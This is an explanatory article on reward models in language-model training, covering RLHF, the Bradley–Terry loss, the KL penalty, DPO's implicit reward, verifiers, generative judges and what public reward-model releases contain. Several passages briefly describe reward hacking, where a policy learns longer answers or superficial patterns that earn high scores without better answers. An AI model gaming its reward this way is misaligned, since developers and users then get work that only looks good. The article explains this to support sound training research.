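# Reward models released separately from the instruction-tuned models they help to train

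## How an instruction-tuned model is made and where the reward model enters

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a rating of the answer's quality, usually a single number. Companies and research groups that build AI assistants use reward models during training to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This training produces an instruction-tuned model, which is a language model that follows requests. Many developers publish the weights of these models, the numbers learned in training, so that anyone can download and run them. Fewer publish the reward model they used. When they do, outsiders can score answers with it, train other models against it, or study what the developer chose to reward. How well each of these uses works, and whether publishing is wise, depends a good deal on where in training the reward model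 is used.

### From predicting text to answering requests

Training begins with a base model, a network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in text from the web, books and code. Lambert estimates in *Lecture 1* of a course on these methods that modern base models are trained on roughly five to fifty trillion tokens. This gives them a great deal of knowledge but does not train them to answer users. Lambert's example is the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, an instruction-tuned model, replied in a full sentence that Bush was president, gave the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

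The first step from one to the other is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People, or nowadays often other language models, write example answers to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of each token of the example given the prompt and the tokens before it. In symbols, for a prompt x and an example answer y*, training minimises

−Σₜ log π(y*ₜ | x, y*₍before t₎)

where π(· | x) stands for the probabilities that the model assigns to answers. The tokens of the prompt usually do not count towards this sum, so the model learns how to respond and not how to ask, as Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of the same course, puts it. From this stage on, the literature refers to the language model as the policy, a word from reinforcement learning for a rule that picks an action in a given situation. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole answer.

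*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes a weakness of imitation. The SFT objective does not distinguish important errors, such as an invented fact, from unimportant ones, such as picking the other of two synonyms. It also pushes the model to reproduce every demonstration in the data, including the poor ones. SFT gives the model no signal about which answers are better than others.

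### From comparisons to a reward model

People can supply that signal with fairly little effort, because it is often easier to recognise a good result than to produce or define one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) built a method on this observation and applied it to Atari games and simulated robots, with no language involved. People watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. A network learned to predict a reward that would explain their choices, while the game player or robot trained to maximise the predicted reward. People judged less than one per cent of what the learning system did. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a task for which it is hard to write a reward by hand.

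Stiennon and colleagues used the same idea to train models that summarise Reddit posts, and they published their 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written reference summaries 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had only imitated examples. Parameters are a model's weights, and their number is the usual measure of its size. Some of the advantage arose because the policies had learned to write longer summaries. At 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between models trained on comparisons and models trained only to imitate.

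For an assistant, each data point is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two answers, one of which an annotator has marked as better. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The better answer, called the chosen answer, names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other, called the rejected answer, attributes the colour to the way light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator may be a person, although AI models now do a good part of this labelling.

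Developers typically turn such pairs into a reward model by taking a copy of a language model and replacing its final layer, which produces next-token predictions, with a small layer that outputs one number. They then train the network to give the chosen answer the higher score, on the assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) that the chance that one answer is preferred depends only on the difference between the two scores.

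### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI combined these pieces into a recipe for a general assistant. They turned the base model GPT-3 into a family of instruct models named InstructGPT. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its three steps became the template for later work.

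| Step | What people contribute | Training prompts | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Written example answers | about 13,000 | Starting policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters |
| Reward modelling | Rankings of 4 to 9 answers per prompt | 33,000 | One reward model of 6 billion parameters |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing new; the reward model scores the answers | 31,000 | Final policies of 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters |

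A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs and a ranking of four yields six, so the labellers' work went a long way.

Ouyang and colleagues used a single reward model to train all three policies, the largest of which had 29 times as many parameters as the reward model. They decided against a 175-billion-parameter reward model because its training was less stable, it would have required much more compute in the third step, and the smaller one led to equally strong policies in preliminary tests. They initialized the reward model from a separate 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 rather than from any of the policies it trained, and had tuned that GPT-3 on public question-answering and language-understanding datasets. The reward model was therefore a detachable component from the beginning, though the evidence for this is limited because all the models belonged to the GPT-3 family and most of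 the answers in the comparisons came from the team's own supervised policies.

Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, labellers preferred InstructGPT in 85 per cent of comparisons, and people who had contributed no training data favoured it at about the same rate. In a test with the labellers split into groups, reward models predicted the choices of the people whose data they were trained on 72.4 per cent of the time, and the choices of a group left out of training 69.6 per cent of the time. Both figures are close to the rate at which labellers agreed with each other, which was about 73 per cent.

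OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and, during training, asked them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed this order for the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues state that their procedure aligns the model with a specific group of people, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than with human values at large. Decisions such as ranking helpfulness first enter the reward model through the comparisons and reach the assistant only through the reward model's scores.

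### The training objective

In the third step the policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with high scores become more probable. The quantity to maximise is

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The symbol E denotes the average over prompts from the training set and over answers that the current policy π samples for them. The starting model, usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning, is π₀. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model:

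KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) ]

The penalty is zero when the policy and the starting model agree, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model would rarely have given. Training maximises the average score minus this penalty.

The first term rewards the policy for answers that the reward model scores highly. The second, the KL penalty, discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, according to Stiennon and colleagues. It also keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model saw in its own training, where its scores are more likely to be accurate. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The larger it is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point and the less freely it can move toward higher scores, as Lambert explains in *Training Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. InstructGPT used β = 0.02.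 Ouyang and colleagues also added an optional third term that rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well, because RLHF had made the models worse on some standard language tests.

A little algebra shows how much work β does. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, give a formula that links the score to the policy's probabilities, and solving it for the policy yields the best possible solution of the objective:

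π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The ideal policy is thus the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. (Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses this relation to train on preference pairs without a separate reward model.) If the starting model gives two answers equal probability and their scores differ by one point, the Bradley–Terry assumption implies that people would prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73 per cent of the time. With β at 0.02, the ideal policy would favour that answer by a factor of e⁵⁰, so it would practically always choose it over the other. Over an answer of 200 tokens, this is equivalent to a factor of about 1.3 per token, so the shift is less extreme than it looks. Real training runs for a limited number of steps and may not reach the ideal policy. Still, a weak penalty turns a mild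 preference into a near-certainty, even when that preference comes from a small error in the reward model.

The penalty is common but not universal. According to *GLM-5* (2026), that language model's developers dropped the penalty from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks to speed up improvement.

### Why a release can leave the reward model out

The reward r appears only in the objective that training maximises. Once training ends, any influence the scores had is in the policy's weights. To answer a user, a computer uses those weights to sample one token at a time and does not need to call the reward model. Lambert notes that in the InstructGPT recipe, the model was ready for users as soon as the RLHF step was done.

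In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA published the models documented in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). The list of checkpoints (saved sets of weights) includes base models, finished models, compressed versions of these, and several drafters, which are small helper networks that guess a few tokens ahead so that the main model runs faster. The list does not include the new reward model that NVIDIA trained for the larger of the two systems. Drafters are useful to anyone who runs the model, while a reward model is useful to the small part of the audience that wants to repeat the training, change it, or find out what it favoured. Lambert and colleagues also observed in 2024 that developers describe and evaluate base models and finished policies at length but give reward models far less attention.

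An outsider also cannot simply recover the scores from the finished model. One could try to run the formula for the ideal policy in reverse, comparing the finished model's probabilities with those of its starting model. This recovers the reward only if the starting model is available, training came close to the optimum, and nothing else changed the weights in between. In current pipelines, many other steps change the weights.

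### Several sources of reward at once

By 2026 developers used at least three kinds of reward, which *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists: reward models fitted to human feedback; verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer to a mathematics or coding problem; and rubrics, which divide quality into explicit criteria that another language model grades. Some pipelines use them one after another. For the model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA used verifiable rewards in the main stage, trained on software engineering in a separate stage, and then applied RLHF to improve instruction following and the general quality of interaction.

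For Nemotron 3.5 Super, half a year later, NVIDIA used the first two kinds together and chose the scorer for each answer according to its task. A solution to a programming-olympiad problem earned 1 if it got full credit on the tests and 0 otherwise, while answers without a checkable result went to a reward model. NVIDIA then trained several specialist copies of the model, including an "alignment teacher" for chat. The reward model for this teacher was generative, meaning a language model that wrote out its assessments. It compared each answer with a fixed answer from Google's Gemma 4 31B and marked it on a set of rubrics, and the average mark was the reward. In a last stage, NVIDIA trained the final model on its own answers, shifting its token probabilities towards those of the specialist responsible for each prompt. The alignment teacher handled 20 per cent of the prompts in the first round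 and 30 per cent in the second. No reward model scored answers in this stage, so the chat reward model's preferences reached the published weights indirectly, through the alignment teacher.

GLM-5's developers combined three sources of reward in a single training stage, meant to improve general conversation, because each has different strengths and weaknesses. Fixed rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Reward models that output only a score are steady and efficient to train against, but the model being trained can learn to exploit superficial patterns in them. Generative reward models resist this better, but their judgements are noisier.

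In InstructGPT, one network supplied all of the learned reward, so publishing it would have revealed nearly everything that the third step selected for. A reward model from a pipeline like NVIDIA's shapes less of the finished model's behaviour, mostly its conversation and style. The checkers, rubrics and teachers shape much of the rest.

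## What a reward model computes and how it differs from other sources of reward

Reward models, test programs and rubrics can each supply the score r in the training objective, but they are different kinds of object, and a developer can publish one without publishing the others. The ordinary scalar reward model, the kind OpenAI built for InstructGPT, is simple to define, and the other sources of reward are easiest to understand by comparison with it.

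### From a language model to a single number

Most of a language model is a stack of network layers that turns each token of a text into a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers that encodes the token in its context. A smaller part, the word-prediction layer, is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying this matrix by the vector at the current position gives one number for each possible next token, and these numbers are then converted into probabilities.

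A reward model has a single row of weights, u, in place of this matrix, and the score of answer y to prompt x is

r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

where h(x, y) is the vector at the last token of the answer, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The last token is often a special marker that ends the text. Its position matters because these networks process text from left to right. The vector at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last vector reflects the whole prompt and the whole answer. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, another chapter of the RLHF textbook, gives code for such a model, and the additions to the language model take up only a few lines. Scoring an answer takes one pass through the network, which generates no text.

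### The Bradley–Terry loss

Training sets the weights u and usually adjusts the layers beneath them as well. Under the Bradley–Terry assumption, the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ is

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [ exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂) ] = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For a preference pair with chosen answer y_c and rejected answer y_r, the loss that training minimises is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the choice that the annotator actually made:

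L = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

| Score gap, chosen minus rejected | Implied chance that people prefer the chosen answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |

The slope of the loss equals in size the probability that the model gives to the wrong order. A pair that the model ranks wrongly by one point therefore affects the weight update about a hundred times as strongly as a pair it ranks correctly by five. Lambert notes that developers usually go through the data only once because further passes lead to overfitting.

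The loss does not depend on how much better the chosen answer was. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the score gap inside the loss, which pushed the two scores further apart when the answers' ratings differed more. An answer rated 5 and one rated 2 would have a margin of 3. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. According to Lambert, none of the many proposed variants of the loss has become standard.

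A reward model's standard for a good answer comes entirely from its training pairs and what the underlying language model already encodes. Xiong, Dong and Yang (2024) trained a reward model on general chat comparisons, starting from Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma model. On the safety section of RewardBench, a benchmark built by Lambert and colleagues, it picked the better answer 45 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Adding 30,000 safety comparisons to the training data raised this to 80 per cent and hardly changed the chat and reasoning scores.

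### A worked example

In 2025 the AI developer Skywork published Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of eight reward models. The models' documentation shows one of them scoring two answers to a word problem. Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 to a friend, buys 1 more, and splits the apples equally with her two siblings. Both answers correctly calculate that she has nine apples to share. The correct answer divides them among three people, giving each three. The wrong answer divides them between the two siblings only, gets 4.5, and concludes that each person gets four. The reward model gives the correct answer a score of 23.0 and the wrong one 3.59.

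The gap between the scores is 19.41, and σ(19.41) is about 3.7 billionths less than 1. If that value is taken literally as a probability, people would prefer the wrong answer about once in 270 million comparisons.

This probability is too extreme to take literally. Skywork trained the model on 26 million preference pairs, far too few to measure a frequency that low, and annotators misread questions and click the wrong button much more often than that. The loss is also nearly flat once the gap exceeds about five points, so the training data barely constrain whether a gap comes out at 12 or 19. The gap does show that the model ranks the correct answer above the wrong one with great confidence. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used the same quantity, σ of the score gap, as a measure of confidence to choose which training pairs to check again.

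The scores are also less exact than they look. Skywork lists a second pair, 23.125 and 3.578125, from another program for running the model. Each differs from the original score by one step of the coarse 16-bit number format that the example uses. This rounding alone changes the implied odds from one in 270 million to about one in 310 million.

The scores also come without explanations. The wrong answer leaves Jane out of the division, rounds 4.5 down to 4 without mention, and ends on the wrong number, but its score of 3.59 does not show which fault lowered the score most. Someone with the weights could find out by correcting one fault at a time and scoring each version, which is impossible if the developer keeps the reward model private.

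### Scores for different prompts share no zero

It is tempting to read 23.0 as a high mark and 3.59 as a low one, but the training procedure gives no basis for this. Suppose that someone adds a number c(x), which may differ from prompt to prompt, to the score of every answer to prompt x. The score gap in the loss becomes

[ r(x, y_c) + c(x) ] − [ r(x, y_r) + c(x) ] = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)

Adding a constant c(x) to the reward of every answer to a prompt x doesn't change the loss, because each preference pair compares two answers to the same prompt and the constant cancels. No number of preference pairs can therefore determine c(x). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the constant doesn't change the result of reinforcement learning either. In the formula for the ideal policy, it multiplies the weight of every answer to the prompt by the same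 factor, exp(c(x)/β), which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

If the same model gave a poem 9.0, this would not show that the poem answers its prompt less well than the apples solution answers its own. A score of zero is not a pass mark either. Lambert and colleagues compared the scores of many public reward models and found that few had scores centred on zero. In the model card for *InternVL2.5-2B Multimodal Reward Model*, a small model that scores answers to questions about images, the developer quiyver advises comparing scores only between answers to the same image and question, and not reading them as probabilities. Some developers shift the scores so that they average zero, which is convenient but adds no information about which prompts received good answers.

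The scale of the scores matters, unlike their zero point. Doubling every score would raise a 73 per cent preference to 88 per cent. In the reinforcement learning objective, it would have the same effect on the ideal policy as halving β, the strength of the KL penalty.

### Ratings, reasoning steps and critics

Several other sources of reward closely resemble this model, and papers do not always use distinct names for them. The table shows an example output from each for the wrong answer about apples. Only the score of 3.59 was measured, and the other entries illustrate the form of the output.

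| Source of reward | Output for the wrong apples answer | What someone needs to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 3.59, meaningful only beside the scores of other answers | Its weights |
| Regression reward model | A predicted rating, such as 2 out of 5 | Its weights |
| Outcome reward model | At each token, a probability that the final answer is correct | Its weights |
| Process reward model | A mark for each step: right, right, wrong | Its weights |
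| Critic | At each token, the reward that the policy can expect to earn | Its weights and the matching policy |
| Generative reward model | A written assessment with a verdict or mark | Its weights and its prompt format |
| LLM judge | A written assessment with a verdict or mark | A general language model and a prompt |
| Verifier | 0, because 4 is not 3 | A program and the known result |
| Implicit reward in DPO | A ratio between two probabilities | The trained model and its starting model |

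A *regression reward model* can have the same network and single output as a Bradley–Terry model, but it is trained on ratings instead of comparisons. Annotators give each answer a rating s on a fixed scale, and training minimises the squared error (r(x, y) − s)². The scores then have a zero that all prompts share, provided that annotators use the scale consistently, which is difficult. Liu and colleagues used both people and language models as annotators, and asked them for comparisons instead of ratings because they saw no practical way to hold both groups to one standard. Xiong and colleagues converted existing ratings into pairs by ranking the answers to each prompt by rating and deleting ties. A regression model counts as a standalone reward model because its weights alone are enough to score an answer.

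*Outcome* and *process reward models* are mainly for mathematics and other reasoning. An outcome reward model predicts, at every token, the probability that the answer will be correct. It is trained on single answers labelled right or wrong, and every token gets the label of the whole answer. In the wrong apples answer, even the two correct opening steps would be labelled "wrong". A process reward model avoids this because annotators label each step of its training data separately, often as correct, neutral or incorrect. It gives an output at the end of each step, so it could locate the error in the division. Both types can be published and run on their own like any reward model, but they estimate correctness, whereas a Bradley–Terry model estimates what people would choose. Lambert points out that a model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions is still a Bradley–Terry model,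 although some papers call it an outcome reward model.

The *critic*, or value model, is easy to confuse with these because it too can be a language model with a layer that outputs one number per token. Each number predicts the reward that the current policy can expect to earn from that point in the answer onwards. Reinforcement learning subtracts this prediction from the actual reward, and the difference, called the advantage, determines whether the policy's choice becomes more or less likely. Unlike a reward model, which stays fixed while the policy trains against it, the critic has to keep training because its target changes whenever the policy does. As *Foundations of Large Language Models* explains, the reward model is used to train the critic as well as the policy, so the critic adds no information about preferences. A critic published alone would be of little use to anyone training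 a different model.

Some newer methods, such as group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), do not use a critic. In GRPO, the policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average also removes the unknown constant c(x). The constant does not affect which policy is best, but Rafailov and colleagues argue that leaving it uncorrected can make the training signal noisy and training unstable.

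### Judges that write their verdicts

A *generative reward model* keeps its word-prediction layer and gives its judgement in text. Its developers have trained it for this purpose, so it has its own weights, which they can publish. An *LLM judge* is a general language model prompted to do the same job. Many papers, including *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), call both "generative", but the difference matters for a release because an LLM judge involves no new weights.

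Lambert reproduces the best-known judging prompt, from the chatbot evaluation MT-Bench. It instructs the model to compare two answers on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, and to disregard their order and length. The model must explain its assessment before naming the better answer or declaring a tie. To get a graded score, one can instead ask the model whether a single answer is good and use the probability of the token "Yes" as the reward.

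ToolRM is a family of generative reward models that judge answers containing calls to software tools. *One Model to Critique Them All* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers trained them from Qwen3 language models with four and eight billion parameters. Each model received pairs of answers in which the better one was already known, wrote a critique of each pair and named a winner. It earned a reward of 1 for the right choice and 0 otherwise. The researchers swapped the two answers in half of the cases so that the model could not succeed by favouring a position. They had first tried training on scores for single answers, but the model learned to imitate the spread of scores in the training data and did poorly on unfamiliar tasks. This result is a reason for caution about training on ratings in general, but it comes from a model that writes its judgements and may not apply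 to a scalar regression model.

Written judgements can take account of instructions that a scalar model cannot receive, and they leave an explanation that a person can read, but they are less steady. Zhou and Li gave reward models four answers in different styles and a prompt that suited only one of them. Skywork's eight-billion-parameter scalar model, built on Qwen3, ranked 70.0 per cent of the pairs correctly. A general Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, prompted to rank all four answers at once, reached 69.8 per cent. When the researchers reworded the prompts without changing their meaning, the scalar model gave the same ranking every time in 58 per cent of cases, against 16 per cent for the larger model. Language models wrote all the prompts and answers, and the test measures only sensitivity to style, so it does not settle which kind of model guides training better. It supports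 the view of GLM-5's developers that scalar scores are steady and written judgements noisy.

### Verifiers

A *verifier*, the program that computes a verifiable reward, has no learned preferences and only checks an answer against something fixed in advance, such as a known result or a set of unit tests. For the apples problem, it would extract the final number and check whether it is 3. It would give full marks to an answer that reached 3 through invalid reasoning, and it could not score a poem.

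Some verifiers award partial credit. Li and colleagues scored tool calls against a reference answer to decide which answer in each training pair was better. An answer with the wrong number of calls, or with duplicates, scored 0. Otherwise, each reference call was scored by the fraction of its arguments that the answer matched, provided the answer called the right tool. For example, if the reference call books a table in Paris on 3 May for two people, and the answer has the same city and date but three people, two of the three arguments match and the score is 0.67.

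Unlike a reward model, a verifier needs a reference answer. Telling correct answers from incorrect ones is much harder without a reference, and reward models that had to do so stayed below 80 per cent accuracy on *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for systems that check answers. It can be worth training a reward model on a verifier's verdicts, as Li and colleagues did, because the reward model can judge new tasks that have no known solution, although it makes mistakes.

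### The implicit reward in DPO

Direct preference optimisation involves no separate reward model, yet the finished policy defines a reward. The derivation starts from the ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective, written here with the factor that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over every possible answer y, which is far too many terms to compute. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for the reward gives

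r(x, y) = β log [ π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so it is a constant of the kind that the Bradley–Terry loss cannot detect. When Rafailov and colleagues inserted this expression into the loss, the term cancelled, and with it the sum that nobody can compute. After replacing the ideal policy π* with the policy π that is being trained, they obtained the DPO loss:

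L = −log σ( β log [ π(y_c | x) / π₀(y_c | x) ] − β log [ π(y_r | x) / π₀(y_r | x) ] )

This is the reward-modelling loss with β log(π/π₀) in place of the score. Minimising it trains one set of weights as both a reward model and a policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any Bradley–Terry reward can be written as β log(π/π₀) up to a constant for each prompt, so in principle the method loses no generality.

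A developer who publishes a DPO-trained model has published a usable reward model only if the starting model, π₀, is also available, because the score measures how much more likely training made an answer. Suppose the finished model gives answer A a log-probability of −40 and answer B −30, while the starting model gave them −46 and −31. Training raised A's log-probability by 6 and B's by 1, so with β at 0.1 the implicit rewards are 0.6 and 0.1, and A ranks higher. Someone who has only the finished model would rank B higher, though B may be more probable simply because it is shorter or more conventionally worded.

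When the starting model is missing, evaluators often use the finished model's probability alone, which amounts to setting π₀ to 1 for every answer, as *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes. *RM-Bench* (2024) measured how this affects accuracy for DPO models trained on four different preference datasets. The models picked the better answer 57.5 to 62.1 per cent of the time with the right starting model and 44.6 to 54.4 per cent of the time without it. Two of the four did worse than chance without it.

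Scoring an answer with a DPO-trained model also requires the exact model from which DPO began, normally the checkpoint saved after supervised fine-tuning. The original base model cannot replace it. If the developer continued training after DPO, the checkpoint from the end of the DPO stage is needed too. Even with both checkpoints, scoring an answer means running two language models of the policy's full size, whereas a separate reward model can be much smaller than the policies it trains.

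Researchers disagree about how well the implicit reward works, even when everything needed to compute it is available. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same six language models, with the same data and loss, so that the two kinds differed only in how the score was computed. On new examples from the same chat dataset, the explicit models ranked 75 per cent of pairs correctly and the implicit ones 65 per cent. On mathematics and code, which the training data did not target, the explicit models ranked 62 per cent correctly and the implicit ones 72 per cent.

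Razin and colleagues argue that an implicit reward depends on the particular words of an answer. It adds up changes in the probabilities of individual tokens, and raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning. An explicit model scores a vector that summarises the whole answer, and answers with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. In a small experiment, they trained both kinds of model to prefer answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree. Both kinds ranked every pair correctly in the original wording. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones ranked about 98 per cent of pairs the wrong way round.

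Razin and colleagues found strong evidence against a rival explanation, that an implicit model has the harder job because it must be able to write good answers as well as recognise them. They used a puzzle whose solution is a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. The implicit models told valid routes from invalid ones 99 per cent of the time but never produced a valid route themselves.

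In published models, the implicit reward of a DPO model is less accurate than a standalone reward model in some tests and more accurate in others. The standalone reward model of Tülu 3 8B ranked 62.7 per cent of Zhou and Li's pairs correctly, compared with 55.4 per cent for the DPO-trained version of the same model. In *RM-Bench*, however, DPO models with their starting model available outperformed classifiers trained on the same preferences. The implicit reward can therefore be used to score text, but its accuracy on one kind of text does not reliably predict its accuracy on another.

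### Two hard cases

If a reward model is any trained model that rates answers to prompts, two things developers now publish are borderline cases.

Another source of reward is a written charter, a statement of the values that answers should respect, together with instructions for prompting an open general-purpose model to score answers against it. The team behind the Swiss language model Apertus used a judge of this kind. During training it does the same job as a reward model, taking a prompt and an answer and returning a score, but the developer has trained no weights to make these judgements. The developer instead publishes instructions for building an LLM judge, which must be complete to be useful. Zhou and Li turned one open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, into a scorer in four different ways, and its accuracy ranged from 43.8 per cent, when it rated each answer on its own, to 66.8 per cent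 with the best method. To rebuild a scorer, an outsider therefore needs the charter, the exact version of the model, the full prompt, and the rule for turning the model's output into a number. The outsider can also read the intended values in plain language, which is not possible with a file of weights. However, every score still depends on the general-purpose model's own tendencies, which the charter does not describe.

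The other hard case, a published file of grading rubrics, is clearly outside the definition because it computes nothing until a person or a model applies it. A rubric for the apples problem might give one point for dividing by three people, one for the final answer 3, and one for a clear explanation. Almost any competent grader would agree on the first two criteria, which are close to a verifier written in prose. Two graders could easily disagree on the third, and policies trained with them might learn different styles. The reward therefore depends on both the rubric and the grader, and a release can include or omit the grader.

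## What is published when a reward model is released separately

A user needs several files to reproduce the developer's scores, and several more to find out why the reward model favours one answer over another. Developers usually publish these files on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets, along with a page of documentation called a model card, but few releases are complete.

### The parts of a release

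| Part | What it is for | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, including the scoring layer | Computing scores | Nobody else can score anything |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Putting a conversation into the form the model saw in training | Scores may be wrong with no error message |
| Preference data and labelling rules | Finding out what the model learned from, or training a new one | Outsiders must infer the standard from the scores |
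| Training code and settings | Repeating or changing the training | A new model from the same data may behave differently |
| Test results | Choosing a model and checking that a copy works | Users must run their own tests |
| Licence | Knowing which uses are legal | Companies in particular may have to leave the model alone |

The scoring layer is a tiny part of the weights, 4,096 numbers in a Llama model with eight billion parameters, and software can mishandle it. A program that needs a scoring layer and does not find one may create one from random numbers, and the resulting scores can look normal. *OLMo-2-1124-7B-RM*, a reward model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), had a more visible problem. When Ai2 wrote the model card, the standard software library could not load an OLMo 2 network with a scoring layer unless the user added a fix, and it stopped with an error. One code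 example on the model's Hugging Face page treats it as a text generator and sends it the question "Who are you?", which it cannot answer because it has no word-prediction layer.

The tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and the chat template adds the markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Both must match those used in training. After releasing OLMo 2, Ai2 noticed that its finished models split text by different rules from its base models, so it retrained the finished models. In January 2025 it released the new versions under the old names and added "-preview" to the names of the originals. Scores reported for "the OLMo 2 reward model" may therefore come from different weights. Skywork advises users of its reward models to leave out system prompts, the standing instructions before a conversation, and to stay within 16,384 tokens. Its example code also deletes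 a start-of-text marker that could otherwise appear twice.

*Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026) distinguishes four levels of disclosure for training data in general. A list of sources mainly helps people check legal rights, and the exact mixture helps theoretical evaluation. The filtering method is most useful for replication, and the full dataset is most useful for developers who want to build on it. Preference data also need the rules that annotators followed, because a pair of answers and a label do not show which criteria the annotators applied. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, NVIDIA also had people write justifications for their choices. The dataset adds comparisons to answers that already had ratings, so that researchers could train Bradley–Terry and regression models on matched data. NVIDIA used it to develop a method that combines the two approaches.

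Developers may release a reward model's weights without its training data. The InternLM2 reward models have public weights, but according to Skywork, they were trained on 2.4 million preference pairs that their developers kept private.

Test results and documentation are often the weakest part of a release. The performance table on Ai2's card covers instruct models and has no score for the reward model. The card also gives conflicting accounts of the model's lineage. Its opening text describes the model as a variant of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 that went through DPO, while a later entry gives the 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint as its starting point. The later entry is probably right, since it fits the model's name.

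### When the developer publishes the reward model it used

A reward model is most informative about an instruct model if the developer used it to train that model. NVIDIA published such reward models for all three sizes of Nemotron 3, a family it announced in December 2025. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company promised to release weights, training software, recipes and all the data it had the right to redistribute.

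The reward model for Nano, the smallest of the three, is NVIDIA's *Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM*. This generative reward model takes a conversation, a new request and two candidate answers, and returns a helpfulness score for each answer and a score that ranks them. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA made it by training a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen3 family with GRPO. Each training step used 128 prompts and eight assessments per prompt, and accuracy rose steadily on two public benchmarks and an internal test. NVIDIA chose this design over a Bradley–Terry model because other researchers had found that generative reward models generalise better, which lowers the risk of reward hacking, where a policy earns high scores without giving good answers.

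This reward model has 235 billion parameters, almost eight times as many as the 30 billion in Nano, the policy it helped train. InstructGPT's largest policy, by contrast, was far bigger than its reward model.

In March 2026, NVIDIA released an updated reward model for Super, the middle size, called *Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM-2603* (2026) and built on the same Qwen3 model. The main checkpoints in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) are the base model, the finished model, a compressed copy and the reward model. The reward model's full name, Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B-A55B GenRM, suggests that NVIDIA built it from Ultra rather than from Qwen3. According to NVIDIA (2026), users can give it their own principles for judging the two answers. On each of the three model cards, NVIDIA names the instruct model that it trained using the reward model.

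Far more people can download these models than can run them. At 16 bits per weight, the two Qwen3-based models are about 470 gigabytes each, and Ultra's is about 1.1 terabytes.

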